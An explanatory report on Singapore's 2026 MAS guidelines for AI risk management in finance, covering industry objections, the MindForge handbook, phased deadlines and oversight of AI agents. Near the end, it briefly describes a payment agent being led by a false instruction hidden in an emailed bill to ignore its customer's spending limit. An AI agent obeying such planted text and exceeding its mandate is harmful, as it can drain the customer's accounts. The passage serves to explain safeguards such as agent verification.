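MAS took comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition period from the date of issue, according to Linklaters. The final Guidelines allowed a second year for the life cycle controls and capability requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert.

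## The MindForge handbook and the final Guidelines, 2026

### What the industry asked for

On 30 January 2026, the day before the consultation closed, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA) sent MAS a 13-page reply. It has about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. ASIFMA supported the draft's general approach but wanted lighter or clearer expectations in nearly every part. Many of its members would have to comply, so they have an interest in lighter expectations, but they also know what compliance would cost.

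ASIFMA called the scope too broad. It feared that a firm would need full AI governance even for a minor internal tool, such as one that looks for anomalies in data, and it wanted each life cycle control to scale explicitly with risk. MAS kept the broad scope. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the final Guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that each firm should decide how best to meet them based on the nature and scale of its AI use. The draft already gave firms this flexibility, so it at most partly addresses ASIFMA's complaint about individual controls.

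The disagreement over suppliers was more fundamental. A bank that buys a fraud model can test it on its own transactions, but it may not know if the company that prints its statements uses AI to schedule deliveries. ASIFMA argued that most suppliers will soon use AI somewhere, and that firms can't apply life cycle controls to software running entirely inside another company. It asked MAS to cover only AI that a firm procures, and to discuss how to divide responsibility so that suppliers answer for what they control.

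MAS appears to have decided against this. Firms will be accountable for AI used in delivered services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The word "operate" matters because ASIFMA wanted to exclude much of the AI that suppliers run themselves. A good argument for MAS's position is that a customer harmed by a bank's chatbot usually has no contract with the company that built it, and the bank chose that company. But a firm can be accountable for a supplier's AI without testing all of it, and it is unclear how much checking MAS expects in a case like the printing company's.

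ASIFMA got more of what it wanted on timing. Its members accepted the proposed 12 months on condition that MAS supplied checklists, toolkits and templates, but they also asked MAS to consider a longer or phased timetable. MAS chose phases and gave firms a second year for some of the work. ASIFMA had said that the AI inventory, life cycle management and supplier governance might need phasing, but the inventory is in the first phase, so firms still have only a year for it.

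It is unclear how MAS answered the rest of ASIFMA's main objections:

| Proposal in the draft | ASIFMA's objection | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated committee where AI risk is material | Most firms already have risk or cybersecurity committees that can do the job | Freedom to use existing committees, including regional or global ones |
| An inventory of all AI use | Recording every detail of every use would be a heavy burden and discourage adoption | Full entries for higher-risk uses and short ones for the rest |
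| Complexity as one of three dimensions of risk | A simple model can do serious harm, and a complex internal tool may do little | Ratings based on impact and reliance, with complexity as a secondary factor |
| Reproducible results | Some models keep updating, so the same test may not give the same result | Records of the method that an auditor can check |
| Kill switches | Some systems can't be shut off at once | Clarity on when slower or partial measures are enough |

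The objection to considering complexity is partly persuasive, but complexity makes faults harder to find, so a firm that ignored it might overestimate how well it understood a system's impact. The draft already allowed firms to give complexity less weight.

Some of ASIFMA's requests are hard to reconcile. It wanted MAS to keep to broad principles because detailed rules go out of date, and it objected to the draft mentioning specific types of processor. But it also asked MAS to define protected attributes for Singapore, explain how to handle proxies for them, and say what firms should tell customers about AI. It asked what "materially dependent" on AI means, then warned that a fixed threshold could stop firms from judging this for themselves. Its members disagreed about whether MAS should publish a template for the inventory, since some feared that an optional template would become a requirement.

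### MindForge phase two

An industry handbook can offer this kind of detail without adding to what supervisors expect. MAS published one from phase two of Project MindForge on 20 March 2026, while it was still reviewing the consultation responses. Phase two covered all AI, not only generative AI. The phase two consortium's 24 members included banks, insurers and capital markets firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

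The consortium's toolkit centres on the AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook, which gives practical guidance on older forms of AI, generative AI and AI agents. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) explains that a supplement accompanies the handbook. According to Linklaters, the consortium also wrote an Executive Handbook for firms with different levels of experience in AI.

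The main handbook has four parts, which cover oversight, risk management, life cycle controls and capability. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* matches these to the four parts of the draft Guidelines. The handbook calls the capability part "Enablers", meaning the skills, infrastructure and other resources that a firm needs for the other three.

The toolkit includes case studies from participating firms. Other firms can copy these examples, but they are weaker as evidence of which controls work, because firms have little reason to disclose their failures.

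The following example, invented for this report, goes through the four parts in order. A travel insurer wants a generative AI system to read customers' medical bills and recommend how much to pay. The board decides how much error the insurer can tolerate, and an executive takes responsibility for the system. Staff then add the system to the inventory and rate its risk high, because a wrong figure could leave a customer with hospital debt.

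Next, testers run the system on 500 old claims for which they know the right payment:

| Type of bill | Claims | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Printed | 460 | 442 (96%) |
| Handwritten | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 470 (94%) |

The system scores 94% overall but gets nearly a third of the handwritten bills wrong. If those bills come mostly from clinics in poorer countries, most of the mistakes will affect customers who fall ill there. The insurer therefore sends all handwritten bills to its claims staff. It also tracks how often staff correct the system's other recommendations, to notice if the system gets worse.

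That control requires staff, which the handbook's fourth part addresses. If the insurer receives 2,000 claims a week and 8% have handwritten bills, staff must process 160 claims a week by hand. An insurer that has already cut its claims team to save money may not have enough people to do this properly.

Four days after MAS released the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its handbook on generative AI guardrails. Rajah & Tann report that an accompanying Excel tool describes each safeguard, shows where in a system's life cycle to apply it and suggests specific controls. The handbook also works through two common uses, summarising documents and writing code.

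### The final Guidelines

MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua lists four key expectations: firms should strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountability; identify, assess and manage those risks throughout the AI life cycle; manage the risks of third-party AI; and apply the Guidelines in proportion to risk. Tan adds that oversight by the board and senior management includes setting the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take), frameworks, policies and procedures.

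The draft already contained all of this, and the final text keeps the draft's main structure. Third-party AI has become more prominent, at least in how MAS presents the Guidelines. The draft listed it as one of twelve areas of life cycle controls, while MAS now names it as one of four key expectations.

The clearest change is the timetable. In place of the draft's single transition period, the final Guidelines have two dates, which Tan gives by section number and Digital Policy Alert by subject. The section numbers have also moved up by one since the draft:

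| Subject | MindForge handbook | Draft | Final Guidelines | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Scope and AI oversight | Section 2 | Section 3 | From 7 October 2027 |
| Risk management systems, policies and procedures | AI risk management | Section 3 | Section 4 | From 7 October 2027 |
| Life cycle controls | AI lifecycle management | Section 4 | Section 5 | By 7 October 2028 |
| Capability and capacity | Enablers | Section 5 | Section 6 | By 7 October 2028 |

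The new numbering could mislead readers of older commentary. A law firm's note from early 2026 may use "section 4" to mean life cycle controls, but in the final text Section 4 covers risk management systems, which firms need a year before those controls.

Some reports give only the first date. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) says firms "must meet" the expectations by 7 October 2027. Xinhua gives the same date and mentions phases, but not when the second phase ends. A firm that planned from these reports might rush its life cycle controls. "Must" is also too strong, since guidelines aren't legally binding.

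The two dates would roughly divide the travel insurer's work into two stages. From October 2027, a supervisor could ask who is responsible for the claims system, whether it is in the inventory and what risk rating the insurer gave it. By October 2028, the insurer should also be able to show its test results, its monitoring and evidence that it has enough trained staff.

This order makes sense because a firm can't choose suitable controls for systems it hasn't found or rated. But for up to a year, a firm may know that a system is high-risk before the Guidelines expect all the controls to be in place. MAS's existing rules on technology risk and outsourcing still apply during that time, but they weren't written for problems such as a model that reads some customers' bills less accurately than others'. A careful firm would add controls to its riskiest systems first, without waiting for the deadline.

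Digital Policy Alert reports that the Guidelines also apply at group level. This matters for a bank with subsidiaries, where one company may build a model that several others use. If each company looked only at its own use, they might all miss how many customers depended on the model.

Foreign firms had asked whether their Singapore offices could rely on head office. ASIFMA wanted MAS to confirm that global boards and committees could meet its expectations if the firm adapted its framework to local conditions. It also wanted firms to be allowed to keep one global inventory and to appoint a senior risk officer based elsewhere in the region. In its consultation paper, MAS had envisaged firms using their parent companies' frameworks, but it is unclear how far the final Guidelines allow this.

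A global inventory would save work, but it has to show which systems affect Singapore. ASIFMA asked whether this should depend on where the customer's account is, where the staff using the AI are based, or whether a global platform includes Singapore. These three tests could give a bank quite different counts of its AI in Singapore.

The Guidelines mainly address how firms manage the AI they use. Advanced AI can also threaten firms from outside, for example by helping attackers find weaknesses in their software. Tan reports that in July 2026 MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce to strengthen the sector's defences against the cyber and technology risks of the most advanced models.

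### AI agents

The final Guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS is also developing more specific safeguards for them. ASIFMA had complained that the draft still seemed to assume traditional machine learning. ASIFMA wanted guidance on how to measure and monitor each agent in a multi-agent system, and on how a mistake can grow as one agent passes its work to the next.

Suppose five agents handle a loan application in turn, and each does its step correctly 98% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A bank that tested each agent separately could therefore approve all five and still have a system that mishandles about one application in ten. In practice the mistakes may not be independent. Later agents may catch some of them, but agents that run on the same model may also miss the same errors.

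Chains of agents also complicate the inventory. ASIFMA asked whether several agents running on one underlying system need separate entries. Separate entries could make the inventory unmanageable, but a single entry could hide that one agent only reads documents while another can move money.

Lim reports that on 3 July 2026 MAS announced it was working with the industry on a framework of safeguards for agents. The work is part of BuildFin.ai, MAS's programme for the responsible development and use of AI in finance. Rajah & Tann had reported in the spring that MAS would form a group of MindForge members and other experts under the same programme. The group would develop frameworks for newer technologies such as agents and help firms put AI risk management into practice. CNA reports that under the July proposals, agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before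 they carry out a task.

These agents work for financial institutions. By November, MAS was also concerned with agents that work for customers, which banks don't choose or control. On 18 November, Singapore's deputy prime minister and MAS chairman announced three "National AI Missions" for finance in a speech at the Singapore FinTech Festival, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026). One is to make transactions by AI agents safe, and the others concern financial crime and lending to small businesses.

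MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, took up the subject the next day in *Advancing the Future of Finance* (Chia, 2026). He warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts, because the safeguards are still too weak, according to *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026). *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that many financial institutions also have no terms or channels yet for agents to use their services.

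Sharing a password with an agent is dangerous. Suppose a customer wants an agent to pay her household bills, up to $500 a month. If she gives it her password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from her. The agent can then do whatever her login allows, which may include emptying her savings account. The $500 limit exists only in her instructions, and an attacker who hides a false instruction in an emailed bill might cause the agent to ignore it.

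MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check an agent's identity, authority and mandate. CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) explains that banks would use it to verify agents before letting them transact, and to determine what they may do and how much they can access. In the example, the bank would know it was dealing with an agent, confirm that the customer had authorised it, and refuse any payment above $500.

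Such a check limits the damage but can't prevent every mistake. An agent with a valid mandate could still pay a fraudulent bill for $400, and the bank would see a transaction the customer had apparently allowed. Checking the agent's identity doesn't settle who bears the loss.

According to Tan, MAS intends to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. Firms may therefore have to set up oversight of agents and decide how to record them in their inventories before they get more specific guidance.
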